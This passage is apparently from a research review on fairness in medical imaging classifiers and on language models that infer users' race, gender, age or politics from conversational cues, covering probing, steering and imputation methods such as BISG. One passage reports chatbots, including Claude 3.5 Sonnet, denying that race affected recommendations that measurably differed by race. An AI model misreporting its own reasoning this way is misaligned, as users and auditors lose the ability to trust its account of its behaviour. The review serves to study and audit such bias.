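Finally, Glocker and colleagues inspected the embeddings directly, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated healthy from diseased scans, and the plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex. In the multitask network, sex showed up mainly in the first direction, disease in the second and race in the third and fourth, so the three were largely separate. Statistical tests still showed that the pleural effusion scores of Black patients were distributed differently. The team found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but warned that these methods can miss weak effects.

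Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues have since examined the remaining gaps on a larger scale in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), using 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public networks. No classifier had a significant racial gap in AUC within MIMIC-CXR or within CheXpert, but the test was not very sensitive. In a typical MIMIC-CXR comparison, a difference of less than about 0.08 would not have counted as significant. False alarm rates at the shared threshold differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert, with median gaps of 12 and 6 percentage points.

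Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained on racially balanced scans, and even in a network with random weights. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a particular bias that a network learned before it was trained to detect disease. Separate thresholds for each racial group could close such gaps without retraining, but only if the clinic knows its patients' race.

### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

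Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, are more worried about encoding. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR to detect pleural effusion, collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or to report "no finding". They also trained classifiers on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 retinal images. They define the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a classifier misses illness.

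Embeddings encoded demographic attributes in all three fields, but the gaps between patient groups varied widely. On chest X-rays, the gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. For retinal disease, it was 43 points between the youngest and oldest age groups but only 3 between women and men. For skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

Among the chest X-ray classifiers, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age with "no finding", 0.71 for race with pleural effusion and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lung, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use demographic shortcuts, relying on a patient's group when they should rely on signs of disease. The correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it, since some training settings might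 increase both encoding and the gap. They are also compatible with Glocker and colleagues' finding that a network trained on photographs encodes race. That finding shows that some encoding is unremarkable, but the disease classifiers that encoded more still tended to have larger gaps.

They then tried five alternatives to ordinary training. Two give more weight to small or badly served groups. Two use an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the patient's group from the embedding, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. One of these, DANN, does this across all patients, and the other does it separately for each diagnosis. The fifth averages a network's weights over the course of training and does not target groups.

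On new patients from the training hospital, ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults, and several corrected ones closed it with a similar AUC. The drawback was in calibration, which is how well the scores match real risks (about 30% of patients who score 30% should be ill). For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

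Yang and colleagues next tested the classifiers on five collections from other sites in the US, Spain and Vietnam. Classifiers that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weak in three. The correlation was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, which means the fairest classifiers in Boston were also generally the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, so classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites.

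A simple sum shows how a fair classifier can become unfair:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate.

One classifier trained on CheXpert wrongly reported "no finding" almost equally often for women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. A hospital buying a classifier therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness results.

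Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a classifier when the new hospital's data aren't available, using 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the classifier whose embeddings encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN did best. This is some of the strongest evidence for removing demographic information, although both the rule and DANN require group labels during development.

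### Subgroup separability

How easily a network can predict a patient's group from an image depends on the kind of image and the attribute. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this ease of prediction subgroup separability. They measured it by training networks to sort images into two groups for each attribute, such as patients under 60 and those who are older. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, repeat these AUCs for eleven dataset-attribute pairs.

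| Dataset | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Separability affects what happens when the diagnoses in the training data are biased. For an image x, a diagnosis y and a group a,

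p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x),

where p(a | x) is the probability that the patient belongs to group a, judging by the image. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and doctors missed the disease in a quarter of B's sick patients, so the training data wrongly list them as healthy. Take an image with unmistakable signs of disease. If it also reveals the group, the network learns a probability of 1.00 for patients in A and 0.75 for those in B. If it reveals nothing about the group, the network learns the average, 0.875, for everyone. Borderline patients in both groups are then more likely to fall below the threshold, but an auditor comparing the groups will see no gap, even with perfect group labels. If B made up only a tenth of patients, the average would be 0.975 and the damage slight.

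Jones and colleagues tested this by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. For each of the eleven pairs, they trained ten classifiers on the altered data and ten on the original data, then tested all twenty on the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in either group. As separability rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed. All the pairs above 0.9 come from chest X-rays, so some other feature of those datasets may have contributed.

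The experiment also clarifies when encoding is a warning sign. When classifiers were trained on the altered labels, their embeddings encoded more about the group where separability was higher. With the original labels, encoding and separability were not significantly related. This suggests that classifiers learn to rely on group membership when biased diagnoses make it useful for matching the training labels.

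The results in the table are encouraging for an auditor who wants to guess a missing attribute from a chest X-ray, but discouraging for some other scans. The AUC for predicting sex from a retinal image is 0.642, which is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Sex is the easiest attribute to predict from chest X-rays, but hospitals more often lack race labels. The AUCs of 0.936 and 0.951 for race measure how well a model separates White patients from everyone else, which doesn't help an auditor concerned about one particular minority. The Emory result for Asian patients shows that accuracy can also drop at a new hospital, and even a few wrong guesses can distort the measured gap between groups.

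### Should developers remove demographic information?

One response is to train a classifier whose embeddings contain no demographic information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing this information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Write Z for the embedding. Removing all information about the group G means that Z has the same distribution in every group: p(z | g) = p(z). The classifier then satisfies demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier violates when disease rates differ, as in the earlier example of two groups with rates of 40% and 20%. For two groups with disease rates π₁ and π₂, the error rates e₁ and e₂ of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity obey

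e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

In that example, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

A weaker version requires embeddings to have the same distribution across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis (p(z | y, g) = p(z | y)). This guarantees equalised odds and allows disease rates to differ between groups. But if sick patients in one group tend to be more seriously ill, the network has to give a severe case in that group the same embedding as a milder case in the other. The scores also can't be calibrated within each group, except in special cases.

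Fairness doesn't require removing demographic information from the embeddings, because separate thresholds for each group can equalise error rates without changing them. Removing it doesn't guarantee fairness either, since embeddings that match across groups in one dataset may not match in the next, and forcing them to match can mean treating similar patients differently. Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding this information might even help, because a network might learn the physical differences that matter for a diagnosis on a continuous scale, which could suit patients of mixed heritage better than a fixed racial category.

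Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* In one experiment, they widened the gap in disease rates between women and men in CheXpert by removing half of the women with fluid in the lungs, then trained classifiers to detect the condition.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Removal across all patients | Removal within each diagnosis |
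|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC for predicting sex from the embedding | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in equalised odds | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in the share of flagged patients who are ill | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In these results, removing demographic information works better than the theory suggests. Even the version that Petersen and colleagues criticise most halved the gap in equalised odds with little loss of AUC, though it doubled the gap in how often a flagged patient is really ill. On a Dutch census dataset, by contrast, it increased the gap in equalised odds from 0.05 to 0.31 and cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Parikh and colleagues suspect that removal often helps because it is incomplete, reducing excess encoding but leaving what the classifier needs. They recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate and fair prediction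 requires, and some will usually be needed.

Jones and Glocker explain that removing demographic information can only help if the information is misleading where the classifier will be used. If ordinary training ignores the information, there is nothing to remove. If training uses it, then it helps to predict the labels in the training data, and removing it must make predictions worse on new data of the same kind. When Jones and Glocker trained classifiers on biased data and tested them on unbiased data, removal helped the disadvantaged group if separability was high, but made predictions substantially worse for both groups if separability was low. Their argument also fits DANN's success when Yang and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers at new hospitals.

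Several researchers report gains from making models encode demographic information less strongly. Sun, Li and Sun (2026) did this in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* and improved fairness across eight combinations of age, sex and ethnicity in CheXpert. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) made demographic features harder to learn without using group labels, by randomly rotating, slanting, shrinking and warping the training images. On the distorted MIMIC-CXR images, the AUC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, and for Asian patients from 0.937 to 0.712. The average AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.744 to 0.724.

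The effect on fairness is less certain. The gap in error rates fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points between racial groups, from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups, and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping. The results also fit poorly with the idea that hiding demographic features closes gaps. The gap between the sexes shrank by 22% even though sex remained almost as easy to predict as before (AUC 0.986, down from 0.992). The gap between racial groups shrank by only 5%, although race became much harder to predict.

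## What conversations reveal about the user

People often reveal more about themselves to a language model than they intend. Researchers use the term "implicit personalisation" for cases where a model infers a trait the user never stated and changes its answers as a result. This can happen even when a service keeps no profile and never asks about sex, age or race, much as a neural network can detect race from an X-ray alone.

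### How a cue changes an answer

A cue is any sign of identity in the input, such as a name, a dialect, a pronoun or a favourite topic. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three small models to recommend jobs and news to "this user", based on ten items from the user's history. Replacing "this user" with "her" or "a senior citizen" changed the recommendations, and roles that hint at age generally changed them more than pronouns did. Earlier chats and stored memories carry cues from one conversation into the next.

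A cue can affect an answer in three steps:

1. The user leaves a cue, for instance by mentioning that they often eat miso soup.
2. The model splits the conversation into short pieces called tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer of the network. These numbers, called activations, resemble the image embeddings described earlier. By the last token they combine information from the whole conversation, and they may come to represent a trait, such as being Asian.
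3. The last token's activations determine how likely each possible next word is, so changing them can change the answer.

A model can also adapt its answers to the topics a user raises without representing who the user is. Someone who has been asking about budget travel may get cheaper suggestions whatever their age. This can still give one group worse answers if its members raise the topic more often.

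Models often rely on stereotypes when they infer a user's preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested leading models and found 48.9% accuracy for preferences that fit a common stereotype, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against one. Accuracy was only 17.5% when the models had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, so a person who asks for gift ideas for a grandmother may later get answers based on the grandmother's preferences.

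### Reading a trait from the activations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A simulated user either stated an identity in the introduction or left it out, then asked for advice six times about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup. The researchers could therefore vary the stereotype separately from the stated identity.

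To find out what a model represented, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the activations h. They then trained a linear probe on these activations, much like the new final layer used to test image embeddings for race. The probe has a list of weights w_g for each group g and another for "no information", and it picks the class with the highest score, w_g · h plus a constant. It was trained only on introductions, so it could not have learned to associate miso soup with any group.

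They also measured surprisal, −log p(g), where p(g) is the probability the model assigns to the group's name as the next word. The group with the lowest surprisal is the model's top prediction.

When the user stated no race, the probe chose "Asian" for Gemma in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked about a trait directly, as in "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers for any trait, so a user can't find out what a model has inferred simply by asking it. Indirect questions were more revealing. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

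The probes are imperfect, however. In neutral conversations, the age probe's predictions drifted towards "child" for both Gemma and Llama, although nothing in the conversations suggested that the user was a child.

### When a stereotype conflicts with a stated identity

Stating a trait usually helped the probe identify it. In neutral conversations, it still recovered the stated trait from Llama more than 90% of the time after six rounds, though this fell to 67% for age in OLMo. Stereotypes about another group could override the statement, most often in Gemma. For users who said they were non-binary or White, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama was more robust, but the probe still inferred the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

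Gemma's answers changed too. The share of its answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the pair of genders.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct this by steering, or adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations: h′ = h + N·w_g. Steering towards the stated group worked well, giving that group the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. When N was too large, the answer became repetitions of the group's name.

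When users had not stated their group, the researchers steered the model towards "no information", but this mostly failed. The model's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before steering. The correction therefore works when users have stated their group, but providers usually lack that information.

### Finding the inference and removing it

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that carry a cue's effect. They used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 50 scripted scenarios, each with a neutral version and versions containing cues to race, gender or age. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. To test a layer, they used a method called activation patching:

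1. Run the conversation with cues and save the last token's activations at that layer.
2. Run the neutral conversation, but replace its activations at that point with the saved ones.
3. Measure how close the probabilities for the next word come to those in the conversation with cues.

Leaving out a small constant that stabilises the division, the score is

1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued),

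where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. A score of 1 means that swapping this one layer's activations reproduces the cue's whole effect on the next word. The highest-scoring layers varied with the model and the cue, so a developer can't locate them once and reuse the result everywhere.

At the ten highest-scoring layers, the difference between cued and neutral activations was generally larger when the recommendations changed more. For cues to Black identity, the correlation between this difference and the change in film plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models. Cues to White identity did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

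Yan and colleagues then averaged the activation differences for each kind of cue to obtain a direction v, scaled to length one, and removed it while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

Setting α to 1 deletes the component along v. A higher value reverses its sign, so with α = 5 a component of 2 becomes −8. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of recommended films associated with a racial group for the model Qwen3-8B.

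| Intervention | Conversations with race and age cues | Conversations with race and gender cues |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore race | −4.9 | −4.4 |
| Exact removal (α = 1) | −5.9 | −1.9 |
| Overshooting (α = 5) | −12.8 | −9.2 |

Exact removal did slightly better than the instruction in one setting and worse in the other. Most of the method's advantage here came from overshooting, which also changed the answers more broadly. Across the three altered models, the recommendations' overlap with the originals was 0.76 to 0.89 at α = 1 but only 0.39 to 0.59 at α = 5. The models lost little general ability, at most 2.8 percentage points on a test of school and university subjects.

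Removing a model's adaptation to one trait can also weaken useful adaptation to another. Removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B cut race-associated films by 13.0 points at the most effective setting, but it also cut age-associated films by 10.4 points. A child whose conversation also contained racial cues might therefore lose suitable recommendations. Mistral-7B separated traits better in one test, where removing the gender direction cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing age adaptation could remove protection for children, and present the method as a diagnostic tool that isn't ready for deployment.

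### Real conversations contain weaker signals

Scripted conversations contain far more stereotypes than most real ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from users who had reported their own demographics. They asked Kimi K2.6 to guess seven traits from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 73.2. Probes on two much smaller models mostly did better than simple guessing, but not by much.

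The team then added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the ends of the conversations. When the average recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. The salaries recommended in two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

The conversation's topic generally predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had talked about job hunting got lower ones. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why their recommendations were slightly lower on average. But topic is only a partial proxy for demographics, since accounting for it reduced the estimated influence of demographic traits by a median of 15%.

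These results weaken the claim that a chatbot routinely works out who its user is and then discriminates. But they concern single conversations, and a longer history reveals more. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on users' chat histories with personal information removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country of residence, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a user's history was enough for stable guesses of country and gender.

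### Answers that follow inferred politics

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT infers a user's whole political outlook from a few opinions. One persona expressed views typical of Republican voters on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, a second expressed views typical of Democratic voters on the same issues, and a third expressed no opinions. Neither of the first two named a party. The researchers gave ChatGPT the opinions through either its custom instructions or its memory of earlier chats, then asked eight questions on other topics.

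When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border to the Republican persona with custom instructions, and clean energy and automatic voter registration to the Democratic one. Even when the answers covered the same subject, the words "local" and "economy" appeared more often for Republican personas, and "global" and "democracy" more often for Democratic ones. Answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for all personas.

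ChatGPT also formed memories unevenly. It stored the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes after one sentence, but it had not stored the Republican persona's opposition after 20 messages, so the researchers had to tell it explicitly to remember.

The examples are suggestive, but the study is small. The researchers asked most questions only once per condition, so chance may account for some of the differences. On a measure of shared vocabulary from 0 to 1, the Republican and Democratic answers scored 0.24 against each other under both methods of giving ChatGPT the personas' opinions. The Republican persona's answers under one method scored 0.23 against its answers under the other. By this measure, changing the party made no more difference than changing the method for the Republican persona.

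### When adaptation is a service and when it is stereotyping

A user who opposes gun control may or may not also want stricter borders. Guessing that they do could save them time or stereotype them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) argue that a chatbot should use a user's identity when the user signals that they want this, stay neutral otherwise, and always disclose when identity has affected the answer.

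When a student asks which universities to consider and adds, "keep in mind, I am Black," the answer should take her race into account. The US has historically Black colleges and universities, founded to educate Black Americans, and a list that ignored them would serve her badly. But when two applicants with the same experience ask what salary to request for the same job, the advice should not depend on their race or sex. Even if one group earns less on average, advising its members to request less would help preserve that gap.

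Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 invented requests for universities or neighbourhoods to seven chatbots. They measured the share of people at each recommended university or in each recommended neighbourhood who were of the user's race. Stating the user's race directly had the largest effect on this share, except for White users. Mentioning something associated with a racial group also raised it, and dialect occasionally had a small effect. Dialect also changed the reasons the chatbots gave. When students had similar grades and the same concerns about cost, the chatbots told Hispanic students more about lenient admissions and Black students more about part-time work.

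The chatbots often denied that race had influenced their recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet later denied using race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no sign of identity. All seven chatbots showed such differences for non-White users, so asking a chatbot whether it used race cannot replace an audit.

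Neutrality is hard to define, because the recommendations given without any cues closely resembled those for users who said they were White. White users got similar results whether or not they mentioned their race, while others had to reveal more to get an answer that suited them. Ignoring identity until someone states it would therefore favour people who already match the default. It would also fail children, who may need answers suited to their age without having stated it.

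Recommending places where more residents share the user's race does not necessarily serve the user better. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of whether an answer changes from tests of whether the change makes the user worse off. The second kind of test comes closer to what matters, but it requires knowing what the user wanted.

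### Why withholding the data does not stop inference

Deleting the demographic fields from a user's profile doesn't remove the demographic cues in the conversation, and removing them can destroy the conversation's meaning, as in the example of Alice and Portugal. Speech adds another cue, though models may use it badly. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models were 61.1 percentage points more accurate at adapting to children with audio of the speaker than with text alone, but 47.2 points less accurate at adapting to adults.

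Telling the model not to use personal traits works only sometimes. When Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tried this, it helped with political questions but not with salaries, benefits, health or law. Instructions can also backfire. After Rotar and colleagues told models to avoid gender bias, the models responded to the word "her" by recommending more news about women's achievements and sports. Their best result was a 74% drop in how unevenly recommendations changed between age groups, but this unevenness can be low even when every group's list has changed completely. Akbulut and colleagues told their chatbot not to speculate about users' traits, so their trial can't show how such guesses affect people.

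### Why the provider's logs do not show the pattern

A chat log records what one user asked and what the model answered, but not what it would have answered without the cue to the user's group. Each answer may look reasonable by itself. The unfairness appears only when groups are compared, which requires group labels. A provider could notice that people who discuss job hunting are advised to ask for lower salaries and still not know that most of them are young. Tests with invented names or dialects would not settle how the provider's actual users fare.

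Using a model to guess the missing labels from the logs reintroduces stereotypes. In the study of anonymised logs, Llama 3.3 70B classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men. It did not correctly identify any user over 45. A provider relying on those guesses would count many women who discuss programming as men and would find no older users to include in an audit of how well the service treats them.

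## Estimating a gap from guessed group membership

An auditor who has no group labels can guess them and compare the guessed groups. The method has three steps:

1. Find data that record people's groups, and use them to build an attribute classifier, a model that guesses a sensitive attribute from other information such as a name, an address or a scan.
2. Apply it to the patients who have no recorded group.
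3. Calculate the disease classifier's sensitivity in each guessed group and subtract one from the other.

The estimated gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, depending on how many guesses are wrong and which patients are guessed wrongly.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to improve race data in health records. It uses labelled data that the Census Bureau already publishes: the racial make-up of each common surname and each neighbourhood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

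P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place).

The sign ∝ means the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a neighbourhood is 80% White and 20% Black, and 1 in 1,000 White people and 4 in 1,000 Black people have a certain surname. The products are 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008, so a patient with that surname and address has a 50% chance of being Black, compared with 20% based on the address alone.

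The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated. This ignores the fact that people tend to live near others like themselves, as Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname list includes only names that occur at least 100 times. The 2010 list has about 160,000 names, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*.

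BISG works well for the largest groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics (equivalent to AUCs) of 0.93 for Black and White people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 0.95 for Hispanic people. BISG is less reliable for American Indian and multiracial people, so *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* left both groups out of its results. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by various methods, including imputation, misclassified over 80% of the people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

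Hospital records suit BISG because they normally contain a surname and an address. The *IDEAL* project is testing it on patient data from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, although the team does not consider it a replacement for asking patients their race. Insurers have the same information. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* had self-reported race for only 19% of a Massachusetts insurer's members and imputed it for the rest from full names, addresses and other data, including the state's vaccine registry.

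A scan separated from the registration record has no surname or address. *RIDDLE* notes that anonymised medical records can lack both, and guesses race from age, gender and diagnosis codes instead. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* guessed the race of children at two Atlanta hospitals from individual and neighbourhood data. Its best methods were right about 84% of the time, but all did worst on Hispanic ethnicity and on the "Other" race category. An auditor can also guess group membership from the scan itself, but this is promising only where subgroup separability is high, as it is for chest X-rays.

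BISG is poorly suited to chat services because they seldom have users' home addresses, and US census tables provide little information about users in other countries. Audits of chat services more often swap invented names.

### Labels or probabilities

An attribute classifier usually gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The thresholded estimator turns these into labels. The auditor picks a cut-off q of at least 0.5, assigns people to a group if their probability for it is above q, and leaves out everyone else. The weighted estimator keeps the probabilities and counts each person partly in every group. Its estimate for group g is

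Σ wᵢŶᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = P(G = g | Zᵢ).

Z now stands for the proxy data, such as a surname and address. The sums for sensitivity include only sick patients, and a patient with a 50% chance of being Black has a weight of 0.5 in the Black group. The medical debt study instead assigned each borrower their most probable race, while the workers' compensation study added up the probabilities because BISG is not designed to label individuals.

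Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how thresholding can exaggerate a gap. In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. A thresholded guess based on address puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in A and everyone in the poor one in B, so the gap appears to be 100 points instead of 40. The weighted estimator gives the correct gap because it estimates approval rates of 70% for A (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0%) and 30% for B (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 0%).

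In a second example, the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true overall gap is 10 points, but the thresholded estimate is 46 and the weighted estimate is 18.4. A similar error could occur in a hospital network if the clinic in a poor district had an older scanner. A thresholded guess based on address would attribute all of that scanner's missed diagnoses to the group that makes up most of the district.

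Chen and colleagues also tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race, guessing race from the make-up of each applicant's census tract. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. A higher cut-off q made this worse and left out more applicants, 63% at q = 0.9 compared with 6.5% at q = 0.5. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps. These errors also matter outside research. US regulators had relied on BISG in a $98 million case against a car lender, which was controversial partly because BISG appeared to overestimate disparities.

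### The weighted estimator's bias

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the weighted estimator's error. Write E for an average over patients, and let 1(G = g) be 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. As the number of patients grows, the weighted estimate approaches

E[P(G = g | Z) · E(Ŷ | Z)] / P(G = g),

while the true value is

E[E(1(G = g) · Ŷ | Z)] / P(G = g).

The first expression multiplies two averages, and the second averages a product. The difference between an average product and a product of averages is the covariance, so subtracting the true value from the estimate gives

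−E[Cov(1(G = g), Ŷ | Z)] / P(G = g).

This is zero if, among patients with the same proxy data, members of group g are as likely to be flagged as everyone else, or if the differences cancel out across the whole population. In the mortgage data, most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The covariance was therefore mostly positive for White applicants and negative for the others, which made the two estimates closer. The weighted estimator understates a gap when the disadvantaged group does worse than its own neighbours, which is often what an auditor most wants to detect.

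The bias also disappears if Z includes everything the audited model uses, because Ŷ is then fixed once Z is known. This should help with scans, where the attribute classifier and the disease classifier can use the same image. But the attribute classifier would have to give the correct probability for every scan. Even if 70% of the patients with a score of 0.7 belong to the group, their scans differ, and the disease classifier may detect disease at a higher rate in one group than in the other.

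### How wrong guesses change a 20-point gap

In the running example, the disease classifier detects 450 of the 500 sick patients in group A and 350 of the 500 in group B, a true gap of 20 points. Suppose the attribute classifier misreads 20% of each group at random:

1. It labels 400 A patients correctly, of whom the disease classifier detected 360. It mislabels the other 100 as B, including 90 detected patients.
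2. It labels 400 B patients correctly, including 280 detected ones, and mislabels 100 as A, including 70 detected ones.
3. The patients labelled A therefore have a sensitivity of (360 + 70)/500 = 0.86.
4. Those labelled B have a sensitivity of (280 + 90)/500 = 0.74.
5. The gap appears to be 12 points.

To correct the apparent gap for errors in the guessed labels, let e be the error rate and s_A and s_B the true sensitivities for groups A and B. The patients labelled A have a sensitivity of (1 − e)s_A + e·s_B, and those labelled B have (1 − e)s_B + e·s_A. The difference is (1 − 2e)(s_A − s_B). With e = 0.20, the apparent gap is 0.6 times the true one, so an apparent gap of 12 percentage points implies a true gap of 12/0.6 = 20 points.

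The correction fails if the attribute classifier's mistakes are related to detection. In every case in the table, the classifier misclassifies 100 patients from each group, and its mistakes in group A are random. The cases differ only in which group B patients it misclassifies.

| Misread B patients | Detected among the 500 labelled A | Detected among the 500 labelled B | Apparent gap | After dividing by 0.6 |
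|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 360 + 70 = 430 | 280 + 90 = 370 | 12 points | 20 points |
| All detected | 360 + 100 = 460 | 250 + 90 = 340 | 24 points | 40 points |
| All missed | 360 + 0 = 360 | 350 + 90 = 440 | −16 points | −27 points |

Real mistakes may well follow such patterns. A poor-quality scan can mislead both the classifier that guesses a patient's group and the one that makes the diagnosis, so the patients whose group is guessed wrongly are often those whose disease is missed. In chat logs, the topic can influence both the guess about the user and the answer. Errors in recorded labels can also hide serious harm. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records masked a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers. A developer who trains a classifier on guessed labels may build the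 same mistakes into it.

Dividing by 1 − 2e also assumes that the groups are the same size. With 900 patients in A and 100 in B, random misreading labels 180 A patients and 80 B patients as B. The apparent gap shrinks to 5.6 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 9.4. The correct divisor is the share of true A patients among those labelled A, plus the share of true B patients among those labelled B, minus 1. Dividing 5.6 by 0.973 + 0.308 − 1 = 0.281 recovers the 20 points. The auditor therefore needs to know the true group sizes as well as the error rate.

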